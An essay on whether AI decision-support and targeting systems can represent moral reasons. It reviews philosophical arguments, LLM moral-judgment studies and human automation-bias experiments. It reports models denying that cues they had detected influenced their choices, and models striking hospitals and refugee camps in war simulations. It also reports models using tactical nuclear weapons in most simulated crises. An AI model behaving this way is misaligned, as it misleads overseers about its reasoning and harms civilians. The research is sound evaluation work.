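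Danaher finds the premise about morality plausible but "wouldn't bet [his] life on it", and he doubts that anyone could prove it to everyone's satisfaction. He thinks the premise about machines overlooks machine learning, in which the machine infers its own moral principles from many examples instead of having programmers write them down. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because today's language models learn from text and feedback, not from a complete list of moral rules. They still run on exact instructions, but instructions for learning from examples are not a moral code, just as the laws of physics that govern a judge's brain are not a legal code.

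Even if both premises were true, step 3 would not follow. A program that could not weigh every moral consideration might still respond reliably to one of them. If McDowell is right, any finite set of rules will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it might do so rarely, and the tracking condition allows some failures.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in moral judgment and mistakes in carrying out a decision. They concede that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than soldiers do. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick the wrong target 150 more times than the machine. It would be hard to justify those extra mistakes on the ground that the soldier understood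 morality better.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument is meant to apply even to a machine that made excellent decisions. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that it is wrong to deploy a combatant who does not act for the right reasons when deciding whom to kill. They say an autonomous weapon cannot do so because it cannot act for reasons at all. They conclude that deploying one is wrong, though they allow that other considerations could outweigh this objection.

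Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes the two imaginary soldiers that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use to support the first premise. Racist Soldier fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but he kills because he hates the enemy's race. Many people would still object to deploying him. Since a machine has no hatred, they add Sociopathic Soldier, who is unmoved by killing people. They think deploying an autonomous weapon is like deploying him.

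The Sociopathic Soldier case is less convincing. An army has good reason to fear that such a man will break the rules when nobody is watching, but that fear is about what he will do. If we suppose that he never breaks them, any remaining objection seems to be about his character, and it is unclear whether a similar objection applies to a machine.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom made the original objection, later acknowledged another difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They write that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. Garry Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), arguing that a weapon that cannot act for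 the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one.

Madock replies by imagining a war in which machines fight only other machines, in an area without civilians, and both sides respect the result. Nobody dies, so this war must be permissible. Yet the machines still do not act for the right reasons, so the argument implies that the war is wrong. Madock concludes that the argument rests on the wrong feature of autonomous weapons. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are concerned with decisions "about life and death", and the machines in this war make none. The example shows that acting without reasons is harmless when nobody can be killed, but it does not settle whether acting without reasons matters in lethal decisions.

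### Whether moral agents need consciousness

The second premise, that machines cannot act for reasons, depends on what acting for a reason involves. Skerker and colleagues explain that on the most plausible views it requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Semler disagrees, arguing that a being with no conscious experience could be a moral agent, able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it did.

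Semler considers four abilities that moral agency seems to require, and argues that none of them depends on consciousness. The first is the ability to act intentionally. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular, and the belief still leads her to pack her passport for a trip to Zurich. The second is having moral concepts. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is usually wrong.

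The third ability, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Semler imagines Aleks, who can take a quick route home and injure a bystander, or a slower route and hurt nobody. Aleks must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route in response. On this account, a moral agent cannot respond to moral reasons without representing them, so Semler's view supports step 3 only for moral agents. But a thermometer can track the temperature without being an agent, and software can likewise help a process track a moral reason.

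The last ability is moral understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving an explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. These abilities involve reasoning, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires feelings.

Some philosophers object that a being that had never felt anything could not really understand why harm matters. Semler answers that we can understand the moral importance of experiences we have never had. People who have never been refugees can see why being one matters, and we can know it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like. But everyone in these examples has felt *something*, as Semler admits. She also accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could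 exist is partly speculative. Her argument mainly puts the burden on her opponents to explain what feelings add.

Skerker and colleagues suggest that we understand the value of other people's lives by first caring about our own, with its projects and its eventual end, and then seeing that others care about theirs in the same way. On this view, a machine that neither fears death nor enjoys life cannot take the first step, whereas even a sociopath values his own life. This may be how humans learn that lives matter, but it does not rule out other ways of learning it.

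The dispute is mainly about the appreciation of reasons. Skerker and colleagues accept that designers could program a machine with moral rules, and that it might follow the rules of war at least as well as human soldiers. A machine could therefore have a state that made a child's presence count against an attack, even if it could never appreciate why.

### Whether a tool must act for reasons

A rifle does not act for reasons, and nobody objects to rifles on that ground. Skerker and colleagues write that when a soldier fires at an enemy, "the soldier, not the gun, targets the combatant". They object to autonomous weapons because these choose targets themselves. In their view, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can have moral duties in return. They compare this to a client who lets an accountant see her financial records but does not thereby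 allow the accountant to pass them to another firm.

Michael Robillard doubts that any weapon really chooses. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Robert Sparrow, who objects to autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the strongest form of his argument depends on seeing the robot, rather than the person who sends it, as the killer.

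With a support system, a person decides whether to attack, so the software need not act for reasons if that person does. But it is not enough for the person to have any reason at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has chosen to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin for the result. An officer who decided this way whether to bomb the house would also be responsible, and he might have a reason for tossing the coin, such as saving time, but his decision would not depend on whether the girl was at home.

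An officer can rely on a support system in a similar way to a coin, though the system is much better informed. If he approves a strike only because the software ranked the house highly, his reason is the ranking. The facts for and against the strike influence him only to the extent that they influenced the software. Like the accountant who sends the client's records to another firm, he has passed on a task that others entrusted to him. If he instead examines the evidence and decides that it justifies the strike, the software has only helped him find that evidence.

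### Reasons about how the decision is made

The camera program is a counterexample to step 3, but it involves an outcome reason. The reason against treating persons as mere numbers is a manner reason, because it requires someone to consider, before attacking a person, whether they could honestly justify the attack to that person.

Suppose two units each review the same 100 names and approve the same 80. In one unit, an officer considers whether there is good reason to attack each man. In the other, the staff approve every name with a score above 70. Only the first unit has done what the manner reason requires. Skerker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harm to civilians. If a human and an autonomous weapon calculated the same acceptable number of deaths and attacked on that basis, they "would not be performing the same action".

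A list of correct decisions therefore cannot show that a process tracked this reason. A teacher has the same difficulty when two students hand in the same correct solution and one may have copied it. She can ask each to explain the solution or solve a slightly different problem. An army could likewise ask officers why they approved a particular man, or add test files to the list. One file might describe a man with a high score who has run a bakery for 20 years and whose calls to a known fighter were about bread deliveries.

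An officer who approved the baker as a target would almost certainly not have considered him properly. Rejecting him would be some evidence that the officer had, but not proof, because a second program could spot the deliveries without anyone considering him as a person. Such tests therefore give stronger evidence when they suggest that nobody considered the targets than when they suggest that somebody did.

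A machine can still help a process respond to a manner reason without representing it. Suppose the targeting software has a lock that blocks every strike until an officer has written down why it is justified to attack that particular man. If the officers write honestly, no strike goes ahead unless someone has considered the man. The lock represents nothing about him or what anyone owes him, so step 3 is false of the lock, as it is of the camera program. The lock also shares the camera's weakness of detecting only a proxy, since an officer could satisfy it by pasting the same sentence into every file.

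Tracking a reason does not generally require representing it. A child can be in a house, for example, whether or not anyone represents her presence as a reason. The reason to consider whether an attack on a man is justified is an exception, because nobody can consider this without representing some facts about him as counting for or against the attack. A process can therefore carry out a strike in keeping with that reason only if someone or something in the process represents reasons concerning the person under attack.

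Step 3 can therefore survive in a narrower form that does not require the support system itself to represent reasons. An officer could represent them instead. If Semler is right that moral agency does not require consciousness, a machine might in principle be able to do so too. Applying a table of points would probably not be enough, because a machine that would subtract the same points for a red roof has not considered what anyone could honestly say to the man in the house.

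## Whether current AI systems represent moral reasons

Step 4 of the argument from moral reasons is that support systems do not represent reasons. Armed forces keep most details of their targeting software secret, so outsiders can check this claim only for general kinds of system, not for a particular deployed one. Three kinds can be checked this way: scoring models, which Lavender reportedly resembles; language models, which the American military has bought from several companies; and research designs that store moral reasons separately from the task.

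### What a score contains

A simple scoring model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a model starts at −4 and adds 1 if a man has recently changed his phone, 1.5 if he has changed his address and 3 if he shares a chat group with a known fighter. A man with all three features has a total of 1.5, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−total), converts into an 82 percent probability that he is a fighter. Without the chat group, his total would be −1.5 and the probability 18 percent.

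If the model also subtracts 2 from the score of any man who has run a bakery for many years, the first man's probability of being a fighter falls to 38 percent. The model treats the bakery only as evidence that he is not a fighter, not as a reason against killing him. A government could use the same formula to decide which fighters to invite to disarmament talks, and the bakery would then count against inviting him. A high score leads to an attack only because people have set a threshold and ordered attacks on men who score above it.

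A child's presence at home could even raise the score, because the model would give it a positive weight if fighters in the training data were more likely than other men to have young children.

Step 4 is true of a model that only estimates whether someone belongs to an armed group, which is how the officers and Yossi Sariel's book describe the scoring in Gaza. It is false of a weighted sum that subtracts points from the value of a strike when a child is present, because that formula represents a reason against the strike. A larger model might combine thousands of features in ways nobody can follow, but if its training rewards only correct predictions of membership, there is no reason to expect it to represent anything as counting against a killing. The limits on civilian deaths in Gaza reportedly came from officers' superiors, not from the score.

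### Whether a language model's verdicts follow the facts

Language models learn from text that is full of moral argument. If someone asks one about bombing a house with a child inside, it will probably name the child as a reason not to, but that answer is weak evidence on its own that the model represents moral reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

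One way to test whether a model tracks a moral reason is to check whether its verdict changes when the relevant facts change, but not when only the wording does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models this way. In one of its three scenarios, a model working in technical support must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The price has five levels, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. The researchers wrote each level in five wordings and ran every combination 100 times.

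Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. In another scenario, about a chemical spill, models intervened more often as the threatened harm grew, unless they already intervened nearly every time. But for eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points. In a third scenario, about disclosing a financial company's data policies, six models split their choices almost evenly.

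Libert and colleagues conclude that no model expressed a coherent policy across the three scenarios. They leave open whether a model has a stable policy that the wording obscures or no stable policy. The scenarios were few and scripted, but the result matters for targeting because a model may respond sensibly to the stakes on average across five wordings, while its recommendation about a person on a target list would rest on one file. If two accurate summaries of the same intelligence led to opposite recommendations, an officer could not treat either recommendation as a response to the facts.

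Consistent verdicts are also not enough to show that a model represents moral reasons. In the chemical scenario, several smaller models scored well for consistency, but they did what an engineer asked no matter how serious the spill was.

Models do better when they only have to list the morally relevant features of a case. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for such lists on 1,000 short moral cases. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation, and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The number of features often changed, but their content mostly did not. The team points out that a model that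 gave the same vague list for every case would also look stable.

Three models, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, took both tests. They seem to identify moral considerations more consistently than they act on them, though the comparison is loose because one team reworded cases and the other added distractions. When a model mentions a child at the target, that is evidence that it represents her presence, which is the second of the four grades of response to a reason. It is weaker evidence that the model counts her presence against the attack, which is the third grade. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats spotting a relevant feature, giving it weight and assigning a moral reason to it as separate skills.

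Some changes to a case fall between new facts and new wording. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They spelled out the benefits, described the victims' suffering vividly or made the victims members of "your family", without changing the number of people or the outcomes. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to favor breaking the rule. The judgments of the 132 people they surveyed also shifted, but people responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to the stated benefits.

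A model has no family, so it lacks the special reasons that family ties can give a person. In targeting, a vivid account of what an enemy rocket might do could make a model more likely to recommend a strike than a plain account of the same expected damage.

The way a person tells a story can also change a model's moral verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 kinds of change to the content of 2,939 everyday conflicts reversed 12.4 percent of four models' verdicts. When one narrator ended by saying they had done nothing wrong, instead of asking whether they were at fault, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator.

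### What happens inside the models

A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it has an internal state that counts against an action. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can look for such a state and alter it. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this with 14 fairly small models. They used 227 pairs of phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and had each model complete a sentence that called the conduct good or bad.

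Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The team copied the output of one head at a time from the run about comforting the child into the run about mocking the child. If the model's verdict on mocking then improved, that head had helped cause the verdict.

The ten heads singled out in each model were just as important for other kinds of judgment, such as whether it is prudent to inspect a tent before a trip or polite to greet a host. When the sentence included the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the others (a ratio of 1.00, plus or minus about 0.08). On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing the ten heads eliminated 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the models' judgments of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 percent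 for ten random heads.

The models also hold information about which standard applies. When the team asked which standard a pair involved, such as morality or etiquette, each model gave the annotators' answer 81 to 92 percent of the time. This information affected the verdicts only slightly. In seven of eight models, removing the internal signal for moral words weakened the preference for the better moral option by 2 to 11 percent.

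These results are some evidence for the third grade, because the models have internal states that favour one kind of conduct over another, and their verdicts depend on those states. The same states also serve for etiquette, but this does not matter much, since an officer might use the same parts of his brain to judge cruelty and bad manners. A bigger difficulty is that the heads respond similarly when something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. They may therefore carry something closer to "this is bad" than "this is a reason not to do it". The evidence is also limited because the phrases were short and the models were completing sentences, not choosing actions.

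Liga and colleagues also show how easily one can mistake a cue for a moral concept. In one model, they found 91 internal features that were active on moral prompts, with an average activation of 0.150. Replacing the last word, "morally", with "typically" reduced the average to 0.007, while adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. This suggests that the features were mostly detecting the word "morally".

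Sauter and Schirmer could make a model more or less responsive to the context of a dilemma by altering its internal activity. This is further evidence that internal states affect moral verdicts. It also means whoever controls a model could make it less responsive to considerations that ought to restrain it.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An officer who reads a model's explanation needs to know whether the reasons in it influenced the recommendation. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested five model families with choices such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. They compared each model's choices with and without a cue favouring one group, such as the user saying they would prefer to save the young. A cue changed how often the models chose a group by an average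 of 15 percentage points. Nearly 18 percent of the statistically significant effects went against the cue.

The team then asked models in a sample of trials whether anything had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78 percent of the trials from cases where the cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference. The results varied by model. DeepSeek acknowledged the effect in 92 percent of such trials on these life-saving choices, though there were few of them.

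The 78 percent figure does not mean that all those answers were false. Suppose that a cue raises the share of choices for one group from 50 to 65 percent. The cue may have changed as few as 15 choices in every 100, so in many trials the model would have chosen the same way without it. But the cue must have changed some choices, so a model that denies its influence nearly every time must sometimes be wrong, and the officer has no way to tell which denials are true.

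The text a model writes before it answers can still affect the answer. *MoReBench* (2025) replaced models' own reasoning about moral dilemmas with an expert's argument for the opposite choice, and the models' choices changed. The paper concludes that written reasoning is "moderately faithful" in such cases. This is compatible with the denials, because an argument can influence a decision while leaving out something else that influenced it. Human explanations have the same weakness, but an army can test a model thousands of times on the same case.

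*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change the factor that a model identifies as decisive. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a strike is that a child was in the house, an evaluator can remove the child from the file and change nothing else. A second rejection would show that the child's presence was not decisive, while an approval would give good reason to think that the model had represented her presence as counting against the attack, at least in files like that one.

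### The law of war and simulated crises

Knowing a legal rule is easier than applying it. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that existing tests show what models appear to value, but not whether they can work out what a principle requires in a particular case.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military law and doctrine, includes a sample question in which an attack on a target of significant military value will probably kill 15 civilians. The model must name the main legal constraint. The correct answer restates the rules of proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right by remembering them. The model does not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive for this target, which is what a commander has to decide.

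Results from human rights law, a neighbouring field, suggest that applying the law is hard for models. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, where 1 is perfect. Targeting law has its own rules, so these scores don't show how well models would apply distinction or proportionality.

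Simulations test what models do when such rules conflict with their goals. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts between six countries, with a single model playing all six. In each of the 14 turns, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

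| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 67 percent | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17 percent | 0.90 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and even LLaMA 3.1 used only a little over 1 percent of the available actions on civilian targets, so the models mostly avoided such targets. But these failures differ from the one at Minab, where the data reportedly described a school as part of a base. In the simulations, the list of options named the hospital and the refugee camp, so missing information cannot explain the strikes. Either the model did not treat the presence of civilians as a reason against the attack, or other considerations outweighed that reason, which the principle of distinction does not allow.

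In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents escalated the action it had chosen.

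GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation. Shortly before one of the all-out wars, the model described its plan for several tactical nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The description uses the right legal category, but this moral vocabulary did not lead the model to choose a restrained option instead of an expanded nuclear campaign.

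One could object that the models were playing a game in which nobody could die and the aim was to win. A person who launches missiles in a board game hasn't shown how they would act as president. The objection weakens any prediction about real crises, including reassuring ones. If a model can treat a simulation as a game, its good behaviour in a test is not strong evidence that it would behave well in a war.

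None of this shows how deployed military models behave. Drinkall lists American contracts, including one for a version of LLaMA adapted to military planning and several agreements in 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. He warns that his tests of public models do not prove how privately adapted ones will act. Developers have also released newer models since these experiments. Military versions may have better instructions and access to legal advice, or they may lack restraints that civilian versions have. An army could check this by running the same tests on its own system, with realistic files and the wording its analysts use.

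### A separate module for reasons

A language model mixes what it has learned about morality with everything else it has learned. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "flattening problem", because one opaque process handles both the pursuit of a goal and the moral limits on it. The paper's design, GRACE, separates the two, and Baum and colleagues cite it as a way to build such limits into an AI agent's structure.

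GRACE has three parts. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can be a language model, then chooses the action that best serves its task within those limits. Before the system acts, a guard checks whether the chosen action is of a permitted type and blocks it if not. A person or committee, called the moral advisor, corrects the system by explaining what it should have done and why.

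The moral module stores reasons as rules that hold by default and ranks them for cases where they conflict. In the worked example, an AI therapist has a rule to protect private data. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The system keeps the patient's location private and does nothing. The moral advisor explains that the system should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule. If the same patient writes again, the system will permit a report, and the guard can check that the number the system proposes to call is an emergency line.

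This arrangement partly addresses the worry that no fixed list of rules can capture morality, because a new fact can override a rule without deleting it and the moral advisor can add exceptions as cases arise. Baum and colleagues go further and assume that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another.

A targeting version might contain a default rule that a child's presence in a house is a reason not to attack it. The system would then have an explicit state representing the child's presence as counting against the strike, so it would represent a reason, and step 4 would be false of it. Anyone could inspect the rule, and a lawyer could challenge it, but the system would still not appreciate why children matter.

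A targeting system would still have two problems. The module can apply its rule only if its data show that a child is there, so outdated data would mislead it as they would an officer. The ranking also may not settle every conflict. In the therapy example, the patient later asks the system not to intervene, so the rule about following the patient's wishes conflicts with the rule about reporting harm, and neither outranks the other. GRACE then permits both actions and leaves the choice to the decision module, which may consider its own task. In a targeting system, the module that pursues military goals would therefore decide such conflicts, unless the designers required it to refer them to a person.

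The approach is at an early stage. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier version for software that learns through rewards and penalties. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a prototype that learned it had a reason to rescue a person after a moral judge corrected it, though experiments also exposed limitations. Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated a full implementation of GRACE, including how reliably it follows its rules and how much worse it performs its task. Public accounts of Lavender, Gospel and Maven do not describe a module of this kind.

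### How far step 4 holds

Step 4 is false of all possible support systems taken together, because a reasons-based design represents reasons by construction. It is probably true of systems that only score people for membership of an armed group. For language models, the answer depends on how reliable a representation has to be. Their verdicts often respond to moral facts, and internal states that count for or against conduct help to cause those verdicts. But a change in wording can affect a verdict as much as a change in the stakes. Language models are therefore more accurately described as representing some reasons unreliably than as representing none.

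Step 4 is only about representation, and a system can represent a reason without being responsible for anything. Someone might object that only a real agent can represent a reason. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models should not be regarded as bearers of moral judgment or responsibility. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that they can't represent reasons.

Combining systems does not automatically help. Suppose a language model reviews names from a scoring model, and each file contains only a score, a phone record and an address. The language model may be able to treat a child's presence as a reason against an attack, but the files don't record who else is in the house. The model could at most point out that this information is missing.

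The reason against treating persons as mere numbers is even harder to represent. An army could have a language model write thousands of polished justifications within hours, one for attacking each man on a list. The test file about the baker would also be useful here. If the model rejected him as a target, and kept doing so when analysts reworded the file, it would at least have represented facts about him as counting against the attack. But the attackers could not honestly give him an explanation that nobody had read or accepted.

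## Whether human reviewers can supply the missing moral judgment

The main reply to the argument from moral reasons is that a human reviewer can supply the moral judgment the software lacks. An officer who reads the program's output may know that a man is a baker, or that children sleep in his house, and can stop the strike.

This reply is right in principle, but whether it is true of a particular army depends on more than a human signature. Suppose the software wrongly lists the baker. The process tracks the reason against killing him only if the reviewer would probably notice the mistake and the strike would then not happen. That requires four things:

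- Time: the officer can examine the file properly before the strike.
- Independent evidence: the officer can learn things about the man that did not go into his score.
- An intelligible account: the officer can find out why the software recommended him.
- Freedom to refuse: a refusal stops the strike, and superiors do not punish it.

If any of these is missing, the baker will probably stay on the list. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people overseeing AI in general need both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to do something about it. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means, which creates an illusion of control.

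In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) hold that people must fill three roles in the use of weapons: catching failures that the machine would not correct, answering for what happens, and acting as moral agents. They call the first the "fail-safe" role and consider it particularly important for support systems. To fill it, reviewers must be able to check the software's inferences, reach considered judgments about its recommendations, estimate the consequences of following them, and filter out bad advice. Otherwise, they write, there is only a "procedural façade of control".

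A reviewer has to do more than act as a fail-safe. When the software correctly identifies a fighter, there is no failure to catch, but to avoid treating him as a mere number, someone must still consider whether they could honestly justify the attack to him. This is part of acting as a moral agent, and a reviewer could be excellent at spotting errors without ever doing it.

### Why a reviewer needs the software's reasons

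*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical personnel manager, Herbert, whose software ranks job applicants. Herbert thinks April, a Black woman, is one of the best three, but the software leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have found that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or rejects her.

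A person is directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but if the software is biased and he has good reason to trust it, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

An officer can be in Herbert's position. Suppose she reads a man's file and thinks he is probably a baker, but the software gives him a score of 83. The score may be based on a misreading of his bread deliveries, or on intercepted messages that she has not seen. If she approves the strike, she knows that the man has a high score, but not whether he is a fighter.

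Baum and colleagues think that a human reviewer faces a dilemma when the software doesn't explain its recommendations. If the two agree, the recommendation was pointless, and if they disagree, the reviewer has no way to resolve the disagreement. The first claim is too strong, since two analysts who reach the same view from different evidence both have reason to be more confident. But if the reviewer and the software rely on the same phone records, their agreement adds little.

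As a remedy, Baum and colleagues favour a "reason explanation", which identifies the main considerations that led the system to its output, whether or not those considerations are true. For the baker, the explanation might be that he often calls a known fighter and has moved house three times since October. The officer can then check what the calls were about and whether the baker moved because of evacuation orders. Baum and colleagues count information as one of the system's reasons if it played the right part in producing the recommendation, without assuming that the software reflects on anything.

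But the reasons behind a model's score concern only whether the man is a fighter, so the officer would have to draw on her own knowledge and moral understanding for reasons against killing him.

Baum and colleagues accept that an officer can sometimes avoid this problem by relying on the software's track record, but point out that a track record can be hard to establish. It is especially hard if an army does not check whom its strikes have killed. An officer who approves a man as a target only because the system is usually right has also decided about him by an error rate, and so is open to the objection against treating persons as mere numbers.

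### What people do when a machine disagrees

People often defer even to worthless advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had volunteers play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

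| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1 percent | 65.0 percent |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8 percent | 41.3 percent |

Since most first answers were right, most of the robot's objections were wrong. The robot had also introduced itself as fallible, but participants in the second experiment still gave its ability at the task an average rating of 3.78 out of 5, and their own 2.85.

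Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to model real military procedures. One unrealistic feature was that volunteers had nothing to check once the symbol disappeared and could only weigh a faint memory against the robot's assessment. But an officer who sees only a score and a location has no more evidence than they did. Volunteers who kept their answers had been about 66 percent confident in them beforehand, compared with 49 percent for those who changed theirs, so better evidence might have made people harder to sway.

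*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst. The evidence was often good enough to check that advice. After AI advice, participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it.

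These participants were members of the public, not soldiers or intelligence analysts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

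The cadets also paid attention to how well developers had tested the adviser. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Members of the public changed almost the same share in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Human review is much more useful when reviewers base their trust on evidence of reliability than when they are merely suspicious of machines.

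Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from software. Both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and on average four out of nine included AI advice, which comes to about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, which is nearly the full number.

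The study is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets also had no superiors demanding more targets. In all these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer with a target list usually sees the recommendation first. Amoroso and colleagues expect this to matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Officers may therefore defer to recommendations more than the participants did.

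More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, an officer who reviews 50 names a day will see a mistake about once every two days. Staying alert for such rare mistakes is hard, but over a long campaign they would still kill many people.

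### Following advice that fits a prejudice

Reviewers who are willing to override software can also do so selectively, in line with stereotypes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants, on how people used predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The experiments found no general automation bias, since participants overrode the prediction when the evidence contradicted it. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

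Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow algorithmic advice more often when it matches stereotypes about a group. They did not find it in their third experiment, which tested civil servants after a scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system. They suggest the scandal had made civil servants more aware of biased algorithms.

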